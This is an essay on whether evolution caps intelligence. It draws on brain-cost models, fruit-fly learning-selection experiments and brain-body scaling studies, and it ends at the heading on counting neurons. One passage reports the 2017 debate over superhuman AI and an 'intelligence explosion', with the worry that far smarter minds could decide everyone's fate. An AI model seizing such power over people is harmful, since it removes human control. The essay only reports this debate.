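# Ecological niches and the limits of intelligence: what animal evolution does and does not show

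## The claim that intelligence is fitted to a species' way of life

Animals differ widely in what they can learn, remember and work out. A bumble bee can learn to get food from almost any flower, and from tunnels and mazes that scientists build. A digging wasp interrupted while measuring the hole for its larva has to start the whole routine again. Biologists explain such differences much as they explain differences in teeth or running speed. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection keeps a mental ability only where it helps animals leave more offspring. On this view, a species' intelligence fits its way of life and has no general tendency to rise.

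Intelligence has no agreed definition. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus defines it roughly as the ability to solve problems with a nervous system. She adds that people usually call an animal more intelligent when its behaviour is more flexible and its skills apply to more kinds of problem.

Some writers use the biology to argue for a much larger conclusion, that intelligence itself has a limit, perhaps close to the human level. Their argument has four steps.

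1. Brains are costly.
2. Natural selection therefore favours only the cognition that pays in a species' way of life.
3. So each species' intelligence settles at a level that its environment, its energy budget and its predators set.
4. So intelligence has a limit, or has no general form that anyone could push upwards without end.

Steps 1 to 3 are biological claims that researchers can test species by species. Step 4 is about any possible intelligence, including intelligence in things that never evolved, so measurements of animals such as bats or fish cannot settle it without a further assumption.

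### Costs, niches and the level that pays

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of the energy an adult at rest uses in a day, according to the review by Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*. In young animals, the brain sometimes uses more than half of the energy they take in. Dornhaus also counts as disadvantages the time an animal spends gathering information when it could be eating and the mistakes it makes before it has learned. For example, a newly emerged bumble bee may need quite a while to learn what a flower is.

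Larger animals tend to have larger brains whether or not they are more intelligent, so biologists usually compare relative brain size, which is brain mass relative to that expected for an animal's body mass. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) reports that this measure varies more than a hundredfold among vertebrates. The average bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of a cold-blooded vertebrate of the same size. Relative brain size is a common but indirect measure of intelligence.

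Whether a brain's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on the species' ecological niche, meaning its way of life: where it lives, what it eats, what eats it and what it competes with. The solitary cactus bees of the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus. They hatch able to recognise and handle its flowers, waste no time on anything else and make very few mistakes. Bumble bees have to learn their flowers, which is slow, but they can live in many more places and will presumably cope better when conditions change. Dornhaus stresses that a niche is not a location. Two species can live in the same area, one with a food supply that hardly varies and the other with food that comes and goes.

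Intelligence gives an animal an evolutionary advantage when it raises fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, compared with the alternatives. But more intelligent animals can also be less likely to survive. *The Virtue of Being Simple* (Nautilus, 2026) describes a study in which University of Exeter psychologists tested how quickly pheasant chicks could unlearn an association, which researchers regard as a sign of intelligence. The quick unlearners were less likely to survive. The birds lived on managed land with plenty of food at feeders, and the researchers' best guess was that chicks that stuck to one feeder covered less ground and so met fewer predators. The same flexibility might well have helped chicks survive where food was hard to find.

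Fitness is a property of individuals and their genes, regardless of what is good for the species. A trait can spread because its bearers have more offspring than their neighbours, yet still drive the species to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Dornhaus mentions sabre-toothed cats as a possible example.

Selection of this kind tends to produce uneven abilities. Reed warblers can detect a cuckoo egg that differs only slightly from their own, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like a warbler. This is probably because they reject so many cuckoo eggs that they seldom face a cuckoo chick, so the ability to recognise one would rarely help them.

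The evolved optimum for an ability is the level at which a little more would lower fitness as much as raise it. Such a level exists if more of the ability always has drawbacks but has benefits only up to a point. An experiment at the University of Fribourg suggests what happens above the optimum. Biologists there offered fruit flies fruit laced with quinine, a bitter and harmful substance, and watched which flies afterwards avoided that kind of fruit. They bred from the fastest learners, tested the offspring and repeated this for twenty generations. By then the flies learned much better, but they died younger, and as larvae they competed poorly with ordinary flies. The experiment does not locate the optimum, and conditions in a laboratory differ from those in the wild, but it shows that better learning can come with drawbacks that could keep wild flies from evolving it.

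An optimum can also change, even within one animal's life. Some shrews, stoats and moles lose up to a quarter of their brain each autumn and regrow it in spring. The loss makes them perform worse on cognitive tests but lets them get through the winter on less food. The parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* has a small brain as a larva, which it uses to find a suitable crab, but no brain as an adult, when it lives inside the crab rather like a root system.

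Predators can make an ability more valuable, because prey that learn to avoid them are more likely to survive, or less valuable, as apparently happened with the pheasants. These effects are largely absent for an apex predator, such as the killer whale, which no other species regularly hunts as an adult. Escaping from hunters can therefore have little to do with what holds the killer whale's intelligence at its present level.

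The word "settles" in step 3 makes the process sound more final than it is. Heldstab and colleagues point out that vertebrate lineages of more recent origin tend to have larger brains than the ones they came from, so the balance has shifted towards larger brains many times. Similar niches also do not always lead to similar brains. Lemurs that live in groups face much the same social problems as monkeys but have clearly smaller brains, and the review's explanation is that some lineages can meet the energy needs of a large brain more easily than others. These findings do not undermine the basic idea. Dornhaus writes flatly that evolution does not promote open-ended increases in intelligence or any other trait, and that point is very well established in biology.

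### The step to a limit

The conclusion in step 4 contains two terms that do not come from the biology. One is "limit" in the sense of a ceiling, a level that cannot be exceeded whatever resources go into it. Animals do have some ceilings. For example, a starving mammal can run its brain partly on ketones, which its body makes from fat, but ketones cover only about 60–70% of what the brain needs. A fatter animal can keep this up for longer, but extra fat will not raise the percentage. An evolved optimum is different, because it can be lower than the highest level the animal could reach. The Fribourg flies went well past their natural level of learning within twenty generations, so that level was not a ceiling, and a shrew in January does not have the largest brain a shrew can have.

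The other term, general intelligence, means an ability that carries over to many kinds of problem, including new ones. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, contrast it with skills that work only for the task they evolved for. A bird may have an excellent memory for where it has hidden food and no unusual talent for anything else. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor, *g*, typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in scores. Burkart and colleagues find the evidence from rodents and primates consistent with a similar factor, but they want better tests before anyone equates an animal's *g* with general intelligence, especially in primates.

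Other biologists doubt that such a factor corresponds to anything real in an animal's mind. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and deny that it is a cognitive trait. This bears on the second half of step 4, because if minds are bundles of separate skills, "more intelligence" may not refer to a single quantity that could rise without end. But this doubt is about animal minds, and concluding that no mind of any kind could be general would also require a reason why other minds must be organised in the same way.

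### Three meanings of "capped"

People who describe intelligence as capped may mean that more of it would bring no net benefit. The cap on learning in wild fruit flies seems to be of this kind. It changes with the niche, and the evidence for it comes from counting survivors and offspring. David Klotz makes a related argument in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), although he measures success by how long a lineage lasts rather than by fitness. He calls general intelligence wasteful in stable, predictable environments, and notes that horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000. His argument is about whether general intelligence is worth having in the long run, and it is compatible with intelligence having no upper bound.

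Intelligence might instead be limited by the material brains are made of. Evolution could in principle give an animal more neurons, or neurons that exchange signals faster, but Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes several lines of research suggesting that such changes would soon run into physical limits. Neurons communicate by chemical exchanges that are statistically noisy, and the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin of Cambridge traces the link between information, noise and energy to thermodynamics. Plentiful food and an absence of predators would not remove a limit of this kind, and it might apply to a porpoise as much as to a praying mantis. However, it would be a limit on what neurons can do, and whether it also applied to other materials would depend on how far they share the same physical constraints.

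Finally, "capped" can mean that greater intelligence is impossible for any system, whatever it is made of and however much energy it has. Evidence about what evolution has produced so far cannot establish this by itself. Establishing it would require an argument from physics or mathematics, or from what intelligence is.

If no system could exceed some level of intelligence, then no brain made of neurons could, and no animal would ever evolve past that level, however great the net benefit. But the fact that greater intelligence would bring an animal no net benefit is no evidence that it is impossible.

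The meanings are easy to confuse. James Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, writes that natural intelligence "caps out at two hard ceilings", a lower one for other animals and an upper one for humans. He argues that humans reach the upper ceiling because once language and culture hold very large groups together, natural selection has nothing left to act on, and so there is no more pressure to become cleverer. This would explain why selection stops, but not why a more intelligent being could not exist, and Miles himself limits his conclusion to what can arise naturally.

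### Who draws the conclusion, and why it matters

In 2017, three writers extended the argument from animals to intelligence in general, in reply to predictions of machines far more intelligent than people. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his website The Technium, denied that humans have general-purpose minds and asked what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us". The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in an essay he later republished in The Intrinsic Perspective, compared a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every other in every environment, which he wrote can be defined but is not possible. The AI researcher François Chollet questioned the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design and each improved version does so better still. He thinks intelligence arises from brain, body and environment together,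 a view he restated in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. Whether these writers are right affects how much the long-term future could differ from the present. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points to humans and chimpanzees as a case where a large gap in cognitive ability goes with a large gap in power to shape the world. If minds could exceed ours by a similar distance, whoever or whatever had them might well decide what happens to everyone else. That prospect disappears if intelligence stops near the human level, which is why Hoel thinks it a mistake to rank superintelligent AI with nuclear war among the threats to human survival.

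Someone can also accept one half of step 4 and reject the other. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution made humans specialists in the skills they needed to survive, and that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Yet they propose that the field aim for machines that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do. One of them, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, had already called the generality of human intelligence "simply an illusion" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis argued that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that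 real brains never have enough of any of these, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

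## How natural selection sets a level of intelligence

Biologists often put the case for an evolved optimum into a small model. Let b stand for how much of a mental ability an animal has, for example how quickly it learns. The ability adds an amount B(b) to the animal's fitness, perhaps through better food or fewer accidents. It also takes away an amount C(b), through the energy the brain uses and whatever growth, eggs or safety the animal gives up for it. Selection acts on the difference:

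fitness = B(b) − C(b)

Suppose a mutation gives some animals slightly more of the ability. If the extra benefit is larger than the extra cost, those animals leave more offspring than their neighbours and the mutation tends to spread. The same applies to the next mutation of this kind. The process stops at the evolved optimum, where the marginal benefit (the gain from a tiny further increase) equals the marginal cost, or B′(b) = C′(b).

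The benefit curve is still rising at this point, so a more intelligent animal would find more food or avoid more accidents. But the added burden of growing and maintaining a larger brain would outweigh those benefits.

### Two cases with numbers

Suppose that ability b brings a benefit B = a ln(1 + b), which grows ever more slowly, and has a cost C = cb, which rises by the same amount with each unit. The marginal benefit, a/(1 + b), equals the marginal cost, c, when b = a/c − 1, and this is the optimum. With a = 4 and c = 1, the optimum is 3. Each unit of ability then adds 1 to the cost, while going from 2 units to 3 adds 1.15 to the benefit and going from 3 to 4 adds only 0.89. If a is smaller than c, even the first unit adds more cost than benefit, so the best level is zero. The adult *Sacculina* barnacle, which lives inside a crab, is roughly in this position.

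If the fitness lost per unit of intelligence falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, so that c = 0.01, the optimum rises from 3 to 399. The animal then loses about as much fitness to its brain as before (4 units instead of 3) but has far more intelligence.

In the second case the benefit levels off: B = a(1 − e^(−b)), with the same kind of cost. Here a is the most an animal could gain by behaving perfectly. A bee that feeds from one species of cactus, for example, has only so much to learn about it. The optimum is b = ln(a/c). With a = 10 and c = 1, the optimum is 2.3 and the animal gets 9.0 of the 10 units available. Dividing c by 100 raises the optimum only to 6.9 and the benefit only to 9.99.

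| Benefit | Cost per unit of ability | Optimum | Benefit at the optimum | Total cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing (a = 4) | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Keeps growing (a = 4) | 0.01 | 399 | 24.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Levels off (a = 10) | 1 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Levels off (a = 10) | 0.01 | 6.9 | 9.99 | 0.07 | 9.92 |

If an ability is limited by the resources the brain needs, it increases when those needs become easier to meet. But if it is limited because the environment has little more to offer, the same change has very little effect, and only a new way of life with more to gain from the ability would make much difference. The distinction matters wherever the needs of thinking become easier to meet, whether through a richer diet or a switch from neurons to machines.

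The numbers are only illustrations, since biologists rarely know the shape of the benefit curve for a real species. Two species with the same optimum today could respond quite differently to a fall in the cost of a brain. Even in the second case, b has no upper bound. Each hundredfold fall in cost adds another 4.6 units to the optimum, although the animal gains almost nothing from them.

### When learning beats fixed behaviour

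The benefit curve depends on the animal's surroundings, and a fairly well-developed theory describes how this works for learning. Acquiring information is valuable only when it leads an animal to change its behaviour in ways that raise its fitness (Eliassen 2009). The common summary that changeable environments favour learning is only partly correct.

The behavioural ecologist David Stephens pointed out in 1991 that change between generations favours learning, whereas change within a lifetime can work against it. If every generation meets the same conditions, an inherited preference works from birth and needs no practice. If conditions change from hour to hour, what an animal learned this morning is useless by the afternoon. Learning is most useful when the parents' conditions are a poor guide to the offspring's, but the offspring's own experience is a good guide to the rest of its life.

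Suppose an animal chooses between two fruits twenty times in its life, and oranges are the better fruit in some generations but not in others. An animal that learns spends its first four choices sampling and gets half of them right. After that it follows its experience, which is right 90% of the time, so it makes 2 + 14.4 = 16.4 good choices, or 82%. An animal born with a fixed taste for oranges does better, on average, only if oranges are the better fruit in more than 82% of generations. If the animals live long enough for only six choices, the learner gets 3.8 of them right, and the fixed taste does better if oranges are the better fruit in more than 63% of generations. If experience is right only half the time, learning is no better than guessing.

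*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) reports that theorists broadly agree that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to the evolution of learning, although models define change differently. Direct tests are hard because comparing living species requires many assumptions about their past. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) avoided this problem by evolving populations of fruit flies under known conditions, controlling how reliable smells and colours were as cues. UMSL (2014), the news service of Dunlap's university, reports that some populations evolved to learn about smell better than about colour and others the reverse, as a model had predicted.

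A readiness to learn particular things evolved there. Rats have a similar bias. They learn to avoid a sweet drink if it makes them ill, but not if an electric shock to the feet follows it. In the wild, taste is a good clue to poison but a poor one to most other dangers.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis is a broader version of the idea. It holds that the function of cognition is to help an animal deal with complexity in its environment. Complexity here means variety that matters to the animal. A forest may contain thousands of kinds of leaf, but a hawk doesn't need to tell them apart.

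Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, adds a feedback in which more intelligent animals make the environment more complex for one another, which favours still more intelligence. In the model, a would rise as b rose, and the optimum would keep moving. Gershenson therefore expects intelligence to increase through evolution, but he offers no measurements to support the argument. He also accepts that the resources intelligence requires limit it, that these limits depend on how useful it is, and that individuals can become less capable when their group or surroundings do some of the work for them.

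### Flies that had to learn

The fruit-fly experiment at the University of Fribourg involved both sides of the model. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) started from a stock of 2,000 wild flies and set up eight populations that would benefit from learning and eight controls. In each generation, 150 flies from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes to lay their eggs on, one of orange jelly and one of pineapple. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, which flies can taste but cannot smell. The researchers then replaced both dishes with fresh ones without quinine, and did so again three hours later.

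The experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had been free of quinine at the start. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inherited liking for oranges was no use. The controls lived under the same conditions but without quinine.

Individual flies were not scored on learning, so a fly could also have got more offspring into the next generation by laying more eggs. Better learning would not have spread if it had reduced egg-laying too much. By contrast, breeding from the top scorers in a test favours learning almost regardless of its drawbacks. *Evolutionary Biology of Animal Cognition* (Dukas, 2004) describes an earlier experiment of that kind, in which the share of flies that learned well rose from 19% to 77% in 25 generations.

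At first the quinine had no detectable effect on where the Fribourg flies laid their eggs later in the day. From about generation 15, the selected populations clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter. Mery (2003) estimates in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* that by generation 23 this avoidance gave them a 15% fitness advantage over the controls under the experimental conditions.

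The selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. A single 45-minute exposure to bitter fruit changed where they laid their eggs, whereas controls needed three or five exposures. The selected flies still avoided the fruit three hours after training, while the controls showed no avoidance after two. After seven exposures, however, the controls avoided the fruit just as strongly as the selected flies, so selection had apparently not raised the level a fly could reach with enough training.

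The improvement carried over to apple and tomato, fruits the flies had never encountered. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that it even carried over to a test in which a smell warned of violent shaking. So a very narrow task had improved a fairly general ability to learn what to avoid.

In another experiment, Mery made the same fruit the right choice in every generation. An inherited preference would have been enough, but the flies still evolved better learning, which does not fit the simplest theory. Learning can evidently be useful even in a constant environment, at least while the inherited preference is far from perfect.

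### What better learning cost them

Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether better learning reduces fitness by making larvae compete for food. They put ten eggs from a control population or one selected for learning ability in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed strain, and later counted the survivors by eye colour. With plenty of yeast, selected and control populations did equally well. With little yeast, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and selected flies only about 55%. Crosses between the selected populations did just as badly, so inbreeding was not the explanation. The larvae had not been given any learning task, so the capacity to learn reduced their survival when food was scarce, whether or not they used it.

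Using the capacity to learn also has disadvantages. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, kept flies short of food and, for 24 days, alternated daily between teaching them to avoid pineapple and teaching them to avoid orange. From about day 12, the selected flies laid fewer eggs than flies from the same populations that had nothing to learn. Control flies, which hardly learned under this regime, showed no such decline, although they encountered just as much quinine. Learning may have used up energy, or old memories may have interfered with decisions about where to lay; the experiment could not separate the two. Forming long-term memories seems to be harmful too. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) report that flies induced to form such memories became more vulnerable to extreme stress, such as drying out.

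The selected flies also lived shorter lives, by 15% for females and 10% for males. Conversely, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Kawecki doubts that this trade-off with lifespan matters much in nature, where flies rarely grow old. He thinks the weakness of the larvae is much more important, because wild larvae often crowd together on small patches of food. In another experiment, flies that evolved to grow on very poor food became worse learners as adults.

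The drawbacks of better learning therefore depend on conditions, and they may also differ a lot between species. *What are the costs of learning?* (2019) reports on parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects. Ten generations of selection made the wasps much faster at learning associations, yet their brains were no larger than those of control wasps, and the researchers found only modest trade-offs. If such drawbacks are not what keeps wild wasps slower, the reason may be that faster learning has limited benefits. For instance, a wasp that forms an association after one experience will sometimes learn a coincidence. Other insects look more like the flies. Nautilus mentions evidence that learning may reduce the number of offspring in cabbage white butterflies and the lifespan of bumble bees.

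Lowering the benefit of intelligence should lower its optimal level, and there is some evidence for this too. Male fruit flies normally fight off rivals and court several females. Biologists at the University of Lausanne kept flies in enforced monogamy, which removes most of that competition. Within a few dozen generations, the flies became worse at learning, as Zimmer (2014) reported in The New York Times.

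### Why selection can miss the best design

In the model, mutations can raise or lower ability in small steps. This is not always possible in real animals, so the level at which selection stops may not be the best one possible, even for that animal in that niche.

Some improvements require several changes at once. Suppose that a circuit for forming associations and a store for keeping them each lower fitness by 1 unit, and that having both adds 5 units while having only one adds nothing. An animal with both is then 3 units fitter than an animal with neither. But whichever arises first lowers fitness by 1, so it will usually disappear before the other arises. The animal with neither is at what biologists call a local optimum, where every small change lowers fitness although a larger change would raise it.

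In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) simulated animals that started with random networks. These networks could not yet use experience, so the time the animals spent learning could shrink to zero and stay there. To prevent this, the researchers had to give every animal 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations. After that, the length of the learning period was free to evolve, and learning persisted in a wide range of environments because the animals' better choices later made up for the time they had spent learning.

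Learning can sometimes help a population out of a local optimum, because experience can make up for an inherited design that is only partly right. Kawecki cites a theoretical model in which learning lets populations cross the valley between two fitness peaks. Laland, Toyokawa and Oudman (2020) also say, in *Animal learning as a source of developmental bias*, that learning affects the chance of reaching the highest peak.

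Development also limits what natural selection can produce, since every new design has to grow from an embryo much like the old one. The light-sensitive cells in a vertebrate's eye sit behind the nerve fibres that carry their signals, which creates a blind spot where the fibres leave the eye. An octopus's eye has no blind spot. Vertebrates have had hundreds of millions of years to correct this, but the correction would mean changing how the eye forms. Childbirth may have placed a similar limit on the human brain, one that more food would not remove. Kawecki mentions the hypothesis that infants' large heads are a major cause of complications in childbirth, and that humans came to be born at an earlier stage of development than other apes partly for this reason.

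Selection also needs time and genetic variation. Twenty generations take about nine months in fruit flies and around five centuries in humans, and natural selection is usually much weaker than selection in a laboratory. The Fribourg populations made most of their progress in the first 20 generations and then slowed down, probably because they had lost much of that variation. A population that runs out of useful variants has to wait for new mutations, and by then the climate or the food supply may have changed and moved the optimum. Kawecki's group also tried to breed flies that were better at avoiding a smell paired with shaking, but selection produced no improvement.

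Near the optimum, selection is weak. In the first worked case, an animal with 2 or 4 units of ability instead of 3 is only about 5% less fit. In the simulations in *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* (2025), populations that evolved under identical conditions often ended up with anywhere from 15 to 25 learning episodes, partly because the exact number made little difference. In a small population, chance can easily outweigh such small differences in fitness.

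Finally, many genes affect more than one trait. In the flies, some of the variants that improve learning also speed up ageing, so selection for a long life can make a population worse at learning even if learning is still just as useful. Selection for one trait can also improve an ability that was never favoured directly. The Fribourg flies became better at remembering smells that predict shaking, although this had never helped any fly leave more offspring. Kawecki argues that the human ability to solve differential equations must likewise be a by-product of selection for something else, because it did not help Ice Age hunter-gatherers survive.

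## Comparing intelligence across species: brain size, neurons and tests

The Fribourg biologists could measure learning directly because every fly faced the same two dishes of jelly. Comparing species is much harder, because few tests suit both an animal with hands and an animal with a beak, and most of those can't be used with whales. Brains are easier to compare, since biologists can weigh them in thousands of species. They can then check how well brain measurements match behaviour in the species they can test.

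### How much brain a mammal of a given size has

Larger animals have larger brains, but not in proportion to their bodies. Biologists call a rule by which one body measure changes with another an allometry. The usual rule for brains is a power law:

E = kP^a

Here E is brain mass, P is body mass and k is a constant. The exponent a determines how fast brain mass rises with body mass. If a were 1, every mammal's brain would be the same fraction of its body mass, but if a is smaller than 1, that fraction shrinks as bodies get larger. On logarithmic scales the power law becomes a straight line with slope a.

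Martin and Isler (2010), in *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution*, give a version for 477 species of placental mammals, the group that includes nearly all mammals except marsupials:

log10 E = 0.77 log10 P + 1.66 (E in milligrams, P in grams)

For a 10 g mammal, log10 P is 1, so log10 E is 2.43 and the brain should weigh about 270 mg, or 0.27 g. For a 65 kg mammal, log10 P is 4.81, log10 E is 5.37 and the brain should weigh about 230 g. The predicted share of body weight therefore falls from 2.7% in the small animal to less than 0.4% in the large one. A human brain weighs roughly 1,350 g, nearly six times what the formula gives for a mammal of our size.

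This ratio of actual to expected brain mass is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which the brain researcher Harry Jerison popularized. A species' EQ depends on the line used to predict brain mass from body mass. Jerison used an exponent of 2/3, which gives humans an EQ of 7 to 8, according to *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

Biologists have argued about the exponent for decades because they hoped it would reveal why larger animals have larger brains. The exponent would be 2/3 if brain size followed the body's surface area, perhaps because the brain exchanges signals with the skin and other surfaces. Larger datasets gave an exponent of about 3/4, which is close to the exponent for basal metabolic rate, the rate at which an animal uses energy at rest. But the line is only a loose guide to the brain mass of any particular species.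 Martin and Isler report that mammals of the same body mass can differ 25-fold in brain mass.

### The line is really a curve

Lions and tigers have similar brains partly because they inherited them from a recent common ancestor, so counting them as two independent cases overstates the evidence. Phylogenetic comparative methods use the species' family tree to correct for this statistically. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, applied such a method to 1,504 mammal species to test whether the relationship between brain and body size was a straight line.

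Earlier studies had given each order of mammals (a major group such as rodents or primates) its own line relating brain size to body size, because the slopes seemed to differ. Venditti and colleagues found that a single curve for all mammals fitted much better than separate lines. Their measure of support for the curve was 156, and they treat anything above 2 as evidence for one model over another. The slopes had seemed to differ because orders with small bodies lie on the steep part of the curve and orders with large bodies lie on the flatter part.

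When brain mass is plotted against body mass on logarithmic scales, the slope is about 44% lower among the largest mammals than among the smallest. For example, if the slope were 0.7 for the smallest mammals, it would be about 0.39 for the largest. Doubling body mass would then go with 62% more brain mass among the smallest species but only 31% more among the largest.

The researchers found similar curvature in 1,182 bird species. The same team, Baker, Barton and Venditti, extended the work to 4,679 species, including reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects, in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (2025). They report that one curve fits nearly all of them, and that only a few groups depart from it, such as the plovers and their relatives.

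Using the curve instead of a straight line can change whether a species' brain counts as large or small for its body. For a sperm whale, a straight line through all these animals gives an expected brain weight of about 12 kg. The actual brain weighs about 7.8 kg, so it seems a third smaller than expected. The curve gives about 7 kg, which makes the same brain slightly larger than expected. Any study that used a straight line to rank large animals by relative brain size may need to be redone.

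In *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) used fossils as well as living species and concluded that the slope relating brain size to body size had shifted at major transitions in mammal evolution, often because body size changed markedly. Venditti and colleagues think a single curve explains the pattern without such shifts. On either account, a high relative brain size need not mean that natural selection favoured a larger brain, because the body may have changed instead.

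### Few mammal orders show a trend

Biologists have long suspected that mammals' brains tend to become larger relative to their bodies over time. To test this, Venditti and colleagues estimated how much relative brain size had changed along each lineage from the first mammals to the present. If the lineages that changed most ended up with the largest relative brains, most of the change must have been upwards.

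This held for mammals as a whole, but only because of three orders: rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. In primates, brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of the family tree, while body mass increased along fewer than 65%. The trend lasted more than 55 million years and preceded the much faster growth of the human brain. The other orders also changed, unusually slowly in the case of bats, but with no overall trend in either direction.

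Fossils, however, can seem to show a trend toward relatively larger brains and a larger neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. In *Digitized endocasts and brains*, Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025) measured 172 brains and casts of the inside of skulls from living and extinct animals. They estimate that the neocortex made up about 20% of the brain's outer cortical surface 60 million years ago. It now averages about 50%, with a maximum of around 80% in primates. Martin and Isler also read the fossils of primates, whales and carnivores as showing a general increase in relative brain size.

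The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. An average can rise because a few groups change a great deal, and Venditti and colleagues did find a trend in some groups, including primates and carnivores. The neocortex can also grow as a share of the brain while brain size relative to the body stays the same. Jerison's co-authors add that his older statistical methods do not account for how closely species are related. If relative brain size is any guide to intelligence, the lack of a trend in most orders fits the view that evolution has no general tendency to increase intelligence.

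### What the "curious ceiling" could be

In the University of Reading's *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolution trend*, Joanna Baker says that something stops brains from getting too big in the largest animals, and calls this a "curious ceiling". The evidence supports something weaker than the absolute size limit that the phrase suggests.

Brain mass is still rising at the largest body masses in the data, but more slowly. The curve is also an average, and many species are well above it. A 230 g brain is far from the largest a 65 kg mammal can have, since human brains are six times as heavy. The data also do not show that brain mass would ever stop rising. Venditti and colleagues tried a curve that eventually levels off, and its predictions across the range of real mammals were almost identical to those of the original curve.

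The slowing could have several causes. Large brains might use too much energy for large animals to sustain, or be hard to wire together. Large bodies might also need less extra brain than small ones. An elephant weighs many thousands of times as much as a mouse but has the same number of limbs to control. In that case, the slowing would reflect a lack of further benefit and have little to do with limits on brains.

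Venditti and colleagues tested the first two explanations and could not confirm either. For the energy explanation, they added basal metabolic rate for 572 species, which helped to predict brain size but did not remove the curve. This counts against one simple version of the explanation, but an animal's energy use at rest is not the same as the energy it could spare for a larger brain, so Baker concludes that the role of energy demands "remains to be seen".

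To test the wiring explanation, they used brain scans of 104 species that show how many steps a signal needs on average to get from one part of the brain to another. Accounting for this did not change the curve. Grey matter, which contains the bodies of the neurons, and white matter, which consists mostly of long fibres, also followed the same curved pattern. That would be surprising if thicker or better insulated fibres were the cause. Birds, whose brains are built quite differently from those of mammals, show the same curvature. In their later study, Baker and colleagues report that neuron numbers, diet and environmental temperature do not explain the curve either.

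That study offers a different explanation, based on 376 vertebrate species with measurements of at least ten individuals each. Within most species, larger individuals have larger brains. But the same percentage increase in body mass tends to go with a smaller percentage increase in brain mass in large species than in small ones. Once the statistical model included these differences, the relationship between brain mass and body mass across species no longer curved.

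This leaves the question open, because nobody yet knows why brain mass rises less steeply with body mass within large species. Species also vary a lot around this pattern. Among those where larger individuals had larger brains, a species' average body size explained only about 4% of the variation in how steeply brain mass rose with body mass.

### Do brains lag behind bodies?

Relative brain size might also mislead when a species' body size has changed recently. If a species doubles its body mass within a few hundred thousand years but its brain takes several million years to catch up, its relative brain size will be low in the meantime, although it may be exactly as intelligent as before. If such lags are common, differences in relative brain size partly reflect how recently each species' body size changed.

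*Why big brains?* mentions evidence that brain size lags behind body size in the evolution of carnivores, but not of primates. The primate finding comes from a 1999 study by Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn, who compared pairs of related species. If brain size lags, the larger species should have a small brain for its body in pairs that separated recently, but not in pairs that separated long ago. They found no such relationship. Venditti and colleagues go further and treat apparent lags in mammals as an artefact of fitting straight lines to the curved relationship between brain and body size.

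Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, re-examined the question using the same brain measurements and newer genetic estimates of when the species separated. Time since separation explained about 1% of the variation with the original dates and about 20% with the new ones, and the latter result is statistically significant. Dunbar then sorted the pairs into five clusters and found a much stronger relationship within them, with an average correlation above 0.9.

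The 20% figure is more informative because Dunbar grouped the pairs by how far each lay from a line through the data, which tends to make the points in each cluster line up. The analysis used only 25 pairs, and one of the five clusters contains a single pair, humans and chimpanzees. The analysis also measured brains against a straight line, so it does not rule out the artefact that Venditti and colleagues describe.

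Even if Dunbar is right about the lag, the original idea needs changing, because the brains of monkeys and apes evolved past the size expected for their bodies. Catching up cannot explain this extra growth, and Dunbar argues that selection for life in larger groups caused it.

### Counting neurons

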